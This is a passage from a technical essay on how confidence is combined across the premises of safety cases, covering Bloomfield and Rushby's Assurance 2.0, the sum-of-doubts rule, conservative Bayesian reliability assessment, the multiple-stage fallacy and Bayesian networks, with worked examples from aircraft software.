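The preface is harder to handle, because "there is probably a mistake somewhere" gives the assessors nothing to investigate. Bloomfield and Rushby let developers record a nonspecific worry as a residual concern if they can't find its source, so a safety case can include the same general admission of error as a preface. But a residual concern must pose very little risk, and here the chance that some premise is false could be 63%. Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens when a premise is false.

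### What does it take to accept a claim?

Kyburg's own solution was that we may not always combine the claims we accept. We can accept, for any given ticket, that it will lose without accepting that all of them will. This removes the contradiction, but it is a serious problem for a safety case, where assessors accept the premises only so that they can accept what follows from them together. A milder version would let assessors combine premises until the total doubt became too large.

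Another response makes the threshold depend on the stakes. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists need more evidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects, because the first mistake would be much worse. In a safety case, if a mistake would be bad enough to require 0.99 confidence in the top-level claim, 100 premises with equal doubts need 0.9999 each. This explains why 0.99 for each premise isn't a sensible target in itself, but it doesn't resolve the lottery paradox, which returns at any threshold below one if the lottery is big enough.

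The remaining response separates acceptance from probability. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described acceptance as a policy of using a claim as a premise, regardless of how strongly we believe it. A defence lawyer, for example, can accept that a client is innocent while privately having doubts. On this view, assessors can accept 100 premises and everything they entail, and still report a low probability that all of it is true, without contradicting themselves, because accepting a claim doesn't require judging it very probable.

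Assurance 2.0 mostly resembles this last view. It combines the premises at every step, so it can't use Kyburg's solution. The assessors judge soundness before they assign any probabilities. The stakes also matter, because Bloomfield and Rushby allow weaker evidence for less critical systems.

If probability doesn't decide what we may accept, something else has to. Bloomfield and Rushby look at measures of how much the evidence supports a claim, and one of these measures survives the combining of premises. The philosopher Tomoji Shogenji measures how well evidence $E$ justifies a claim $C$ by

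$$1 - \frac{\log P(C \mid E)}{\log P(C)}.$$

The result is 0 if the evidence leaves the probability unchanged and 1 if it makes the claim certain. Suppose that each of our 100 premises started with a probability of 0.5, that evidence raised it to 0.99, and that the premises are independent both before and after the evidence. Each premise then scores about 0.986. The claim that all 100 are true gets the same score, because its probability rose from less than one in $10^{30}$ to 0.37. An assessor who accepts claims that score above 0.98 can therefore accept this claim as well as each premise.

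This result doesn't settle whether to use the system. The score shows that the evidence gives strong support, but the chance of a false premise is still 63%. Strong support for a claim also doesn't always extend to what the claim entails. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, learning that a card is an ace raises the probability that it is the ace of hearts from 1/52 to 1/4, so the evidence supports that claim. The ace of hearts is red, but the probability that the card is red stays at 1/2. They respond by requiring support for every part of a combined claim, and here nothing supports "hearts".

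Calling the 100-premise argument sound still creates a tension. Bloomfield and Rushby require a justification so thorough that no credible new information would change the decision. Yet assessors with 0.01 doubt in each of 100 premises should expect, on average, one false premise. They could say that 0.99 understates their confidence, but then they should write down a higher figure. Or they could say that a false premise usually wouldn't change the decision, because the system would still be safe.

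### A failed argument can have a true conclusion

Bloomfield and Rushby build this possibility into the logic of Assurance 2.0. When a premise turns out to be false, they mark the parent claim "unsupported" rather than "false". Marking it false would be denying the antecedent, the fallacy of inferring "if not A, then not B" from "if A, then B".

The same point applies to probabilities. Let $A$ stand for "all the premises are true" and $C$ for the top claim. The argument is valid, so $C$ can be false only if $A$ is false, and

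$$P(\neg C) = P(\neg A) \times P(\neg C \mid \neg A).$$

The sum of doubts puts an upper limit on the probability that at least one premise is false, but not on the probability that the conclusion is false when a premise is. The rule therefore has to allow for the worst case, in which the conclusion is false whenever a premise is. With 100 independent premises, the probability that at least one is false is 0.63. If the system would still be safe in 95% of those cases, the doubt in the top claim is $0.63 \times 0.05$, or about 0.03. Even if some premise were certain to be false, the doubt would be only 0.05.

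So a sum of 1 or more doesn't show that the top claim is probably false. But assessors can't assume the 5% without a reason to think that the system would usually be safe anyway, such as an independent backup. That reason has to come from outside the argument or from a better version of it.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, applied this reasoning to estimates of very unlikely catastrophes. They point out that a report which puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the chance on the assumption that its own argument is sound. To get the overall chance, we have to weigh both possibilities:

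$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{sound}) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{sound}) + P(\text{flawed}) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{flawed}).$$

Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

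One in 1,000 isn't a pessimistic estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers which estimated that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of flaws is probably higher.

One example from Ord and colleagues is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Some people worried that it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter. An influential analysis used about 30 steps to put the chance of this below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues note that if each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed. They got that figure by adding the 30 small doubts,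 which is the sum-of-doubts rule, though they don't call it that.

The argument for the collider's safety turned out to have a gap. It relied on the Earth and the stars having survived billions of years of similar collisions in nature. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to notice, so our survival is weaker evidence than it looks. After correcting for this effect, they concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year. The claim that the collider was safe was then better supported than before, even though the original argument for it had failed.

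Ord and colleagues accept the general objection that correcting a flaw in an argument could lower the estimated risk of catastrophe as easily as raise it, but not when the original estimate is tiny. If that estimate is one in a billion, almost any other figure is higher. We have to multiply the chance that the argument is wrong by the expected harm if it is, so a 0.1% chance of a flaw can matter enormously for a collider, while a 63% chance of a false premise may matter little for a machine with a good backup.

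### Putting the consequences into the sum

The risk formula that Bloomfield and Rushby borrowed in 2025 has the same form, with $P_{ok}$ for confidence in the argument and $R_{ok}$ and $R_{\neg ok}$ for the risk with and without it. We can rearrange it as

$$R = R_{ok} + (1 - P_{ok})(R_{\neg ok} - R_{ok}).$$

If the doubts in the premises add up to $D$ (capped at one), then $1 - P_{ok}$ is at most $D$. So the sum of doubts gives an upper limit on the risk, provided the risk is at least as high without the argument as with it.

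Suppose the chance of an accident in a year is one in 100,000 if the argument is right and one in 1,000 if it isn't. The table also shows what happens if the second figure is one in 10.

| Confidence in the argument | Risk if $R_{\neg ok}$ is 1 in 1,000 | Risk if $R_{\neg ok}$ is 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.00002 | 0.001 |
| 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 0.37 | 0.0006 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

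Lowering confidence from the product rule's 0.37 to the zero given by the sum of doubts less than doubles the risk, but an error in $R_{\neg ok}$ can change the risk a hundredfold. An assessor with a large sum of doubts would therefore often do better to find out how the system behaves when the argument fails than to refine the sum.

A single value for $R_{\neg ok}$ is crude, because some premises matter more than others. If $d_i$ is the doubt in premise $i$, and $r_i$ is the chance of an accident if that premise is false, the reasoning behind the sum-of-doubts rule gives

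$$P(\text{accident}) \;\le\; R_{ok} + d_1 r_1 + d_2 r_2 + \dots + d_n r_n.$$

The right-hand side covers every accident, because each one happens either while all the premises are true or while at least one is false. Suppose an argument has 100 premises with a doubt of 0.01 each. For 99 of them, a false premise brings a one in 1,000 chance of an accident. The last premise is that the emergency shutdown works, and if it is false the chance is one in 10. The 99 premises together contribute about 0.001 to the limit, about as much as the shutdown premise alone. The plain sum of doubts treats all 100 alike, a weakness Bloomfield and Rushby noticed in 2022 when they warned that the sum reacts strongly to doubtful subclaims that may only concern unimportant, low-risk circumstances.

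### Are the numbers only for comparison?

In one reply to the puzzle, Bloomfield and Rushby say the numbers are only for comparing arguments, or parts of one argument, so it doesn't matter if all of them are low.

Developers might use the numbers only to compare versions of a safety case, but even a comparison depends on what happens when the argument fails. Suppose one version has a 30% chance of containing a false premise, and a 1% chance that the system is unsafe if it does. For another version, these chances are 10% and 20%. The system is more likely to be unsafe in the second version (2%) than in the first (0.3%), even though the second looks much better if we compare only the doubts.

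The reply also conflicts with Bloomfield and Rushby's other aims. Their risk formula requires an actual value for $P_{ok}$, and so does their explanation of how assurance leads to safe aircraft. An assessor can't put "more than the other argument" into either calculation. They see this difficulty and so leave the final decision to people's judgement of the whole case, but then $P_{ok}$, the most important number, comes from that judgement rather than from their method of calculation.

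### What does the safety of aircraft prove?

In the 2022 report, Bloomfield and Rushby ask how modern aircraft can be so safe when calculations like theirs give low confidence that the aircraft are safe. They offer two explanations.

One is that the calculations ignore how aircraft tolerate faults. Their control systems read sensors and adjust the controls many times a second. A fault that rarely appears will spoil one or two of these cycles, and the next few will correct the result, much as they would correct for a gust of wind. Aircraft also carry duplicate systems that vote on or average their outputs, which masks many small defects as well as the large failures the duplicates were meant for. Bloomfield and Rushby add that this protection isn't perfect, and cite an in-flight upset of an Airbus A330 caused by a small defect.

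This is a good explanation, but it doesn't show that the assessors' doubts about the premises were too high. If the top claim is "the software has no critical faults", duplicate computers don't make the claim more likely to be true. They make an accident less likely if the claim is false, so in the risk formula they lower $R_{\neg ok}$ but don't change $P_{ok}$. If the developers want credit for redundancy, they should include it in the argument and make the top claim about accidents rather than faults.

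The other explanation is that assessors judge each step before the aircraft enters service, and its service record later justifies more confidence than they could have had at the time. That is probably true, but assessors of a new design have to decide before that record exists, and a new kind of system may have no comparable record to use instead.

The safety record also can't refute the sum of doubts, because a lower limit of zero on confidence is compatible with a perfectly safe aircraft. The puzzle is weaker still because the low figures came from generic arguments with made-up confidences, like the four-level tree with 0.99 at every leaf, rather than from the safety case of a real aircraft. We can't tell from accident statistics alone whether engineers' confidence in real premises is far above 0.99, the doubts overlap heavily, or false premises are common and mostly harmless.

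Bloomfield and Rushby also discuss the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which were caused by design faults in the MCAS flight-control system. They argue that the crashes don't count against their account of certification, because Boeing wasn't following the letter or the spirit of the safety rules and the regulator's oversight was weak. But the case for certifying an aircraft also depends on the premise that the developer followed the process and the regulator checked, and the crashes are a reason to give that premise its own doubt.

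### What a defensible number would be good for

A number that assessors could defend would be worth a lot, because they could combine it with testing. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, showed how to do this cautiously. Let $p$ be the confidence that a system has no critical faults, and let $q$ be the chance that it fails on any one demand if it does have such a fault. If the demands are independent, the probability of surviving $n$ of them is

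$$P(\text{no failure in } n \text{ demands}) = p + (1 - p)(1 - q)^n.$$

The second term shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, but the first stays the same, because a system without critical faults never fails critically, however long we use it. If $p$ is 0.9, the system has at least a 90% chance of going its whole life without a critical failure. To get the same assurance for 10,000 demands from a failure rate alone, we would have to show that the system fails no more than about once in 100,000 demands.

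This formula suits the regulators' requirement that no catastrophic failure be expected in the whole life of an aircraft type. Using it to justify the equivalent failure rate, one in a billion per hour, is nearly hopeless. If we assume that a faulty system is sure to fail, $p$ must be at least 0.999999999, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "completely implausible". They suggest that 0.9 might be enough for surviving the whole life of the fleet, though Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) had earlier used 0.99 as an example in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*. Deciding how unlikely a failure must be to count as "not expected" is a choice about stakes, as Rudner would have said.

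Even then, 0.9 isn't enough by itself. If regulators certify ten types of aircraft at 0.9, they should expect one of them to have critical faults, and the public will want some protection from that one. Testing can provide it. After $r$ demands without a failure, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of surviving another $m$ as

$$\frac{p + (1-p)(1-q)^{r+m}}{p + (1-p)(1-q)^{r}}.$$

Nobody knows $q$, so Strigini and Povyakalo use the single value of $q$ that makes this fraction smallest. They prove that no other spread of beliefs about a faulty system gives a lower answer. They call the general approach conservative, and it is now known as conservative Bayesian inference.

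The worst value of $q$ is between the extremes, where a faulty system fails rarely enough to pass the tests but often enough to matter in use. If a faulty system failed on every demand, a single successful test would prove that the system being tested isn't faulty. If it failed once in a trillion demands, the faults would hardly matter.

With $p = 0.9$ and 1,000 tests without a failure, the worst case for the next 1,000 demands is a fault that causes a failure about once in 1,390 demands. A system with that fault has a 49% chance of passing all the tests. After the system passes them, we should be about 95% confident that it has no fault. The chance of surviving the next 1,000 demands is then $0.949 + 0.051 \times 0.487$, or about 97.4%.

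Only the ratio of future demands to past ones matters, so we can tabulate the worst case for any number of tests.

| Prior confidence in no critical faults | As many demands again | Ten times as many | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.828 | 0.596 | 0.500 |
| 0.90 | 0.974 | 0.927 | 0.900 |
| 0.95 | 0.987 | 0.964 | 0.950 |
| 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.990 |

Bloomfield and Rushby say that with a prior confidence above 0.9, the prediction stays well above its floor as long as the tests cover at least a tenth of the demands. At exactly 0.9, "well above" is generous, since the prediction is 0.927 and the floor is 0.900. But the table does show why they want a high prior confidence, because at 0.5 the worst-case chance of a failure over the longer period is about 40%.

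A new aircraft type might make 1,000 test flights before certification, while a successful type may make over 100 million flights. Bloomfield and Rushby propose "bootstrapping" to cover the gap. At first, the regulator needs confidence only in the first few months, with a small fleet. If those go well, the extra flights count as evidence for the next few months with a larger fleet. If the total number of flights doubles at each stage, it takes 17 stages to get from 1,000 flights to over 100 million. With a prior of 0.9, the predicted chance of surviving each stage is 97.4%. The chance of surviving all 17 is at least 90%, although multiplying the 17 predictions gives only about 64%. The product is too low because each prediction is calculated for whichever fault would be worst for that stage, and no single fault can be the worst for all of them.

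### Where the cautious answer can go wrong

The 95% confidence reached halfway through the worked example is not a cautious figure. Strigini and Povyakalo warn against using it elsewhere, because it comes from the value of $q$ that gives the lowest predicted chance of survival, and other values would give lower confidence that the system has no faults. At each stage of the bootstrap, the regulator has to go back to the original 0.9 and the full record of flights. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, note more generally that conservatism is "relative, not absolute". They also extend the method to assessors who can say more about a faulty system, such as how likely its failure rate is to fall within each of several ranges.

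Pessimistic assumptions can produce optimistic predictions. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a system has no faults, and treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely if it does. This seems pessimistic because it implies that a faulty system would fail half the time on average. But a system that bad would almost certainly fail early in testing, so 1,000 successes nearly rule it out. The predicted chance of a failure in the next 1,000 demands is therefore about 0.006%, compared with 2.6% in the worst case.

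A more serious worry is that the tests may not be independent. If they repeat nearly the same situation, a thousand successes may provide little more evidence than one. Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can change the conclusions significantly. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a cautious assessor who can't rule out correlation sometimes has to become less confident in a reliability target as the failure-free run gets longer. This is because a very long run can be more typical of correlated tests on a poor system than of independent tests on a good one. However, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes conditions under which allowing for doubts about independence gives very nearly the same confidence as assuming independence.

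A single critical failure ends the calculation, since it proves the system was faulty and reduces $p$ to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this a strength. When a product reputed to have no design faults fails because of one, people normally withdraw and fix it, and the repaired product needs a new assessment.

### Can the sum of doubts supply the 0.9?

The sum of doubts is well suited to this job in one respect. It gives a lower limit on $p$, and because the worst-case prediction rises with $p$, that gives a lower limit on survival. The result is therefore cautious at every step from the leaves of the argument to the last flight. But 0.9 is hard to reach, because the doubts in all the leaves must add up to no more than 0.1. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical aircraft software, and if each contributed one premise, the average doubt could be no more than 0.14%. When the doubts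 add up to one or more, the rule's lower limit on $p$ is zero, so the worst-case prediction is zero too, however many tests the system has passed.

An expert could simply judge $p$ for the whole system, but Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that such judgements would be accurate. People learn to estimate probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software sees few products and may never learn which of them had faults.

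They suggest relying on a track record instead. If an organisation has built a series of similar products in the same way, and none has shown a critical fault after long use and close scrutiny, that supports a high $p$ for the next one. Nobody can be certain that the earlier products had no faults, but the method still works if we claim only that they would fail extremely rarely.

Rushby and colleagues proposed two ways to get such figures for aircraft. Researchers could ask certifiers to estimate how many of 100 systems meeting a given group of objectives would ever fail because of a flaw those objectives were meant to prevent. Or they could count how many certified systems have been in use without failing in this way. Certifiers may be wrong, and a system that has never failed may still have a fault that nobody has triggered. But neither figure would get worse just because somebody wrote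 the safety case in more detail.

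## When is the sum of doubts too high, and what rules fit those cases?

In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending the sum of doubts and the product rule for general use because, in the larger examples, the top claim ended up with very little confidence and the shape of the argument made almost no difference.

Bloomfield and Rushby trace these faults to a mismatch between logic and probability. A step is valid if the parent claim is true whenever all its subclaims are, but to work out how confident to be, we also need to know why the step has several subclaims. Their main example is the claim that a program has no unreachable code, meaning leftover code that normally never runs but might run after a fault. Testing leaves a doubt of 5%, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, leaves a doubt of 10%. The sum-of-doubts rule gives a correct upper limit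 of 15%, but this is three times the doubt after testing alone, so adding the static analysis appears to lower confidence.

Their new method asks how much of the doubt about the parent the subclaims remove. It has several formulas for combining subclaims, but every step has the form

$$\text{conf}(\text{parent}) = k \times h \times \text{conf}(\text{side-claim}),$$

where $h$ is the combined confidence from the subclaims and $k$ is an optional factor for the strength of the inference. With a single subclaim at 0.8, a factor of 0.95 and a side-claim at 0.9, the parent gets 0.684.

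Bloomfield and Rushby keep the product rule for subclaims that follow one another in sequence, and they keep both old rules as warning signs. Both rules give a much lower result when one subclaim is weak or there are many subclaims, so a low result can help assessors see where to look more closely. The general formula also multiplies by the confidence in the side-claim at every step. If ten steps sit one above another, each with 99% confidence in its side-claim, confidence at the top can't exceed about 90%, however the subclaims combine.

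### Doubts with a shared cause

As with the operating system kernel, an assessor who knows of a shared cause can count it once instead of once for each premise. If a cause with probability $s$ would make all $n$ premises false, then

$$\text{doubt} \;\le\; d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n - (n-1)s.$$

For the fire pump, if a possible lightning strike accounts for 5 percentage points of the doubt in each part, the limit falls from 45% to $45 - 2 \times 5 = 35\%$. This limit holds no matter how the other failures overlap.

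Bloomfield and Rushby's "containment" rule, for doubts that overlap completely, gives the parent claim the highest confidence among its subclaims. This is right when each subclaim would be enough by itself, because a second line of evidence that covers nothing new leaves the confidence unchanged. The rule would be badly wrong for the pump, which can't be 90% likely to work when its valve is only 80% likely to open. Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for it except as a cautious fallback for diverse evidence when nobody can show that the lines are independent.

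### Two lines of evidence for one claim

Engineers often build two different designs for the same job so that one can cover for the other's mistakes. Bloomfield and Littlewood, in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, examined whether different arguments for the same claim could do something similar for confidence. In the 2025 report, the answer for independent lines of evidence is to multiply the doubts:

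$$\text{doubt}(\text{parent}) = d_1 \times d_2 \times \dots \times d_n.$$

For the unreachable code, this gives $0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.005$, or 99.5% confidence. The step also depends on a side-claim that testing and static analysis are diverse enough. With 90% confidence in that side-claim, overall confidence is about 89.6%.

Oddly, this is lower than the 95% from testing alone. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that diversity adds little when the side-claim is doubtful. But the drop comes from multiplying by the side-claim, which gives the parent no credit at all if the side-claim is false. If the two lines turn out to have the same weakness, the developers still have their tests. Assuming that testing deserves 95% either way, confidence is

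$$0.9 \times 0.995 + 0.1 \times 0.95 \approx 0.99.$$

The lower figure would make sense if both lines depended on the side-claim, for example if the side-claim were that the developers had examined the right version of the code.

The doubt can be much higher if the two lines of evidence are not independent. Suppose 2 percentage points of each doubt come from one mistake that would mislead both the testers and the static analysis. The doubt is then about 2.2%, more than four times the figure from multiplying. A shared cause lowers the pump's chance of failure, because three broken parts are no worse than one, but it raises the doubt when one line of evidence is meant to back up another. If we know nothing about the dependence, the doubt about unreachable code could be as high as 5%, so we can only guarantee the 95% confidence from testing. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example with two lines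 of evidence at 49% confidence each. Multiplying the doubts gives 74% confidence, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

They don't discuss another problem, which is that both confidences may include the same starting assumptions. Let the odds of a claim be confidence divided by doubt, so 95% is 19 to 1 and 90% is 9 to 1. If the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the claim is true, Bayes' theorem gives

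$$\text{odds after both} = \frac{\text{odds after testing} \times \text{odds after static analysis}}{\text{odds before either}}.$$

| Confidence before either line of evidence | Confidence after both |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.4% |
| 80% | 97.7% |
| 90% | 95.0% |

In the last row, the assessors were 90% confident before the static analysis and would have been 90% confident after it, so the analysis gave them no new information. Multiplying the doubts still counts the analysis as reducing the doubt from 5% to 0.5%.

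The rule is safe if each doubt is the probability that one line's argument has a false premise, and the two arguments fail independently. The claim can then be false only if both arguments have failed. Assessors normally write $P(C \mid E)$ at a leaf instead, and that figure also includes what they believed beforehand.

### Separate circumstances

Sometimes each subclaim covers a different set of circumstances. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a system that faces two hazards, and split the argument into Hazard 1 alone, Hazard 2 alone, and everything else, including both at once. Each part gets a weight $w_i$, which is its share of the total concern or risk. The weights add up to one, and confidence in the parent is the weighted average of the confidences $c_i$ within each part:

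$$\text{conf}(\text{parent}) = w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + \dots + w_n c_n.$$

In their example, the three parts have weights of 60%, 30% and 10% and confidences of 90%, 95% and 80%, so the weighted average is 90.5%. Multiplying this by the 99% confidence in the side-claim that the parts are separate and complete gives 89.6%.

However, the probability that all three subclaims are true can't exceed the lowest confidence, 80%. It would be 68.4% if they were independent, and the sum of doubts guarantees only that it is at least 65%. Bloomfield and Rushby don't compare these figures with their 90.5% average, which is too high to be that probability. The average is instead the share of the risk that we should expect the system to handle. If the weights are the chances of meeting each set of circumstances, it is also the probability that the system handles the next situation it meets.

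That is what we want when only one of the possibilities is real. Suppose nobody knows which of three suppliers made the fire pump's valve. There is a 60% chance that the first supplier made it, and we are 90% confident in that supplier's valves. The second and third suppliers have the other weights and confidences from the example. Then we should be 90.5% confident that the valve opens. Whether the two suppliers who didn't make it produce good valves doesn't matter, because their valves aren't in the pump.

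A system in regular use may eventually meet every hazard on the list. Suppose that each use brings one of the three sets of circumstances, with probabilities equal to the weights, and that the system fails whenever it meets one it can't handle. If the subclaims are independent, the chance of avoiding failure falls as follows:

| Number of uses | Chance of no failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90.5% |
| 10 | 74.5% |
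| 100 | 68.4% |

The average is correct for a claim about a single use, such as "the system will handle the next emergency". Over a long life, the chance of no failure falls to the probability that all three subclaims are true. The claim "the system can handle every hazard on the list" also requires all the subclaims to be true, so the average doesn't suit it, but the sum of doubts gives a valid upper limit on the doubt about that claim.

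### Steps that follow one another

Some subclaims only make sense if earlier ones are true. Bloomfield and Rushby apply this idea to the seven-day claim from Barrett and colleagues, since a developer can't revise the safety case in response to an attack that nobody has noticed. In a sequence like this, we multiply together our confidence in each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded.

The confidences were 48% for detecting the attack, 81% for revising the safety case and 56% for taking the system offline, and their product is 21.8%. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the subclaims are already conditional, since the five days for revision start when someone detects the attack and the day for removal starts when the top claim becomes false. They conclude that the product is exact here and doesn't need an assumption of independence. Their figure leaves out the side-claim, held with 80%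 confidence, that there are no delays between steps. Including it brings the result back to 17%, so the new reading mainly changes the justification for the number.

The justification needs care because the chain requires confidence in the revision given that the developer detected the attack within a day, and fast detection may indicate a capable team that will also revise quickly. Barrett and colleagues point out that time saved on one activity can be used for another. If detection takes one day, revision three and removal two, the developer misses the one-day deadline for removal but finishes in six days. So even an exact probability that all three subclaims hold can understate confidence that the whole process takes at most seven days.

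The sum of doubts still works for a sequence if we add the conditional doubts. Let $e_1$ be the doubt about the first step, $e_2$ the doubt about the second if the first has succeeded, and $e_3$ the doubt about the third if both earlier steps have succeeded. If anything goes wrong, there must be a step that goes wrong first, so

$$P(\text{something goes wrong}) = e_1 + (1-e_1)e_2 + (1-e_1)(1-e_2)e_3 \;\le\; e_1 + e_2 + e_3.$$

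Suppose three subclaims have confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 when we judge them separately. If we assume that the earlier ones are true, the second rises to 0.89 and the third to 0.95. The exact doubt that all three are true is 0.239. The conditional doubts add up to 0.26, and the separate doubts add up to 0.45. The sum is much too high in this case only because we added the separate doubts instead of the conditional ones.

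Conditional doubts can add up to more than unconditional ones. With the single counterfeit part, each genuine part we find makes the next more suspect. The pump's conditional doubts are 0.10, 0.167 and 0.267, which add up to 0.533 instead of 0.45. Both totals are valid upper limits, so an assessor who has both can use the smaller.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Using separate confidences in a sequence is part of what the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named the "multiple-stage fallacy" in 2016. His example was an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump about a 50% chance at each stage, and so about a 2% chance overall. *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, a critique from the complex-systems institute NECSI, compared this to winning six coin tosses in a row.

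By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets put it at about 75%. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Multiple stage fallacy* allows that a low initial forecast may have been reasonable. The more likely error was giving a candidate who had already passed four stages only an even chance at each of the next two.

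The same thing can happen with the seven-day claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of AI developers are well organised and succeed at each activity 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 30% of the time. Before we know which kind a developer is, our confidence in each activity is 60%, and multiplying gives 22% for all three. But a developer that has succeeded twice is probably well organised, so our confidence in the third activity should rise to 84%. The chance that all three succeed is therefore about 38%.

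Yudkowsky thinks people make this mistake even when they know they should use conditional probabilities, because it is hard to imagine being surprised several times and then change our minds as much as we would if it had really happened. He lists two other errors. People forget that there may be other routes to the outcome, as with the time saved between deadlines. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so adding stages can make almost anything look unlikely. For example, ten stages at 80% each give a combined probability of only 11%.

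Yudkowsky had called the software engineer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work "ridiculous", and Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He had made each probability conditional on success up to that point, and had said so in a footnote. He agreed that conditioning properly is hard, but defended breaking an estimate into stages, which businesses do fairly successfully when they predict how many visitors will become customers. He is right that the multiplication is valid. The mistake is in the numbers people multiply, and calling the whole method a fallacy makes it easy to dismiss an estimate without finding an error in it.

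The stages of a safety argument are usually things that must go right, so judging them separately tends to make the result too cautious. If an analyst instead lists safeguards that must all fail before an accident, judging them separately makes the accident look less likely than it is.

### One set of numbers, eight answers

Bloomfield and Rushby compare their rules using three subclaims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. The table gives recalculated values, where $d_i$ is the doubt in subclaim $i$ and $c_i$ is the confidence in it. It also includes one case they leave out, in which the parent claim needs every subclaim and the doubts overlap completely.

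| How the subclaims support the parent | Formula | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, dependence unknown | $1 - (d_1 + d_2 + d_3)$ | at least 0.55 |
| All needed, independent | $c_1 c_2 c_3$ | 0.612 |
| All needed, in sequence (0.90, then 0.89, then 0.95) | $c_1 \times P(c_2 \mid c_1) \times P(c_3 \mid c_1 \wedge c_2)$ | 0.761 |
| All needed, complete overlap | lowest $c_i$ | 0.80 |
| Separate circumstances, equal weights | $(c_1 + c_2 + c_3)/3$ | 0.85 |
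| Separate circumstances, weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | weighted average | 0.86 |
| Each enough alone, complete overlap | highest $c_i$ | 0.90 |
| Each enough alone, independent | $1 - d_1 d_2 d_3$ | 0.997 |

Bloomfield and Rushby print the weighted average as 0.865, but their terms, $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.85$, add up to 0.86. Their figure would be correct if they had paired the weight of 0.3 with 0.85 and that of 0.2 with 0.8.

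The doubt ranges from 45% down to 0.3%, a factor of 150, so the choice of rule can matter far more than small changes to the confidences. An assessor who wants a higher confidence could get it by describing necessary subclaims as diverse evidence, so the choice of rule needs a written justification, as the numbers do. When nobody knows how diverse lines of evidence depend on each other, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying the alternatives and investigating further if the results are very different.

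They also say that the rules for separate circumstances and for sequences reduce to the rule for diverse evidence, and they take this as a sign that their approach is correct. But the rule for sequences gives the probability that every subclaim is true, while the rule for diverse evidence gives the probability that at least one is. Even if the derivations look alike, an assessor still has to decide which probability the parent claim needs.

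### Modelling the dependence directly

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows showing which ones directly affect which others. Each quantity has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the quantities that point to it. Software can then work out how learning the value of one quantity should change confidence in all the others.

Bloomfield and Rushby use invented numbers to work through an argument that software is correct because it passed its tests. They first use an ordinary argument with three subclaims: the software passed its tests (97%), the specification is correct (99%) and the test oracle is correct (92%). The average is 96%, but the subclaims aren't separate circumstances. The argument needs all three, and the chance that all three are true can't exceed 92%. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the average ignores important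 dependencies, and they replace it with a network that also includes the specification's testability (how easily engineers can test a system against the specification).

| Quantity | Probability |
|---|---|
| Specification is correct | 99% |
| System is correct | 99% if the specification is correct, 50% if not |
| Specification has high testability | 95% if it is correct, 20% if not |
| Oracle is correct, for a correct specification | 99% with high testability, 70% with low |
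| Oracle is correct, for an incorrect specification | 2% with high testability, 1% with low |
| Correct system passes its tests | 100% with a correct oracle, 50% with a bad one |
| Faulty system passes its tests | 5% with a correct oracle, 30% with a bad one |

The specification affects both the system and the oracle, so the two tend to go wrong together. The overall chance that the oracle is bad is 3.4%, but if the system is faulty, the specification is more likely to be wrong, and the chance rises to 35%. A faulty system therefore passes its tests 13.7% of the time, compared with the 5.9% we would calculate if we treated the oracle as independent of the system.

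We can also use the network to see what would happen if the developers changed their process. If they test only when testability is high, the chance that a faulty system passes falls from 13.7% to 7.6%. Bloomfield and Rushby report a fall from 33.07% to 13.33%, but those figures don't follow from the tables they print. The figures fit a network in which a bad oracle passes a faulty system about 86% of the time, instead of the printed 30%. So changing one entry more than doubles the chance that a faulty system passes when testability is unknown. Bloomfield and Rushby say that exploring such changes is often more useful than the values themselves.

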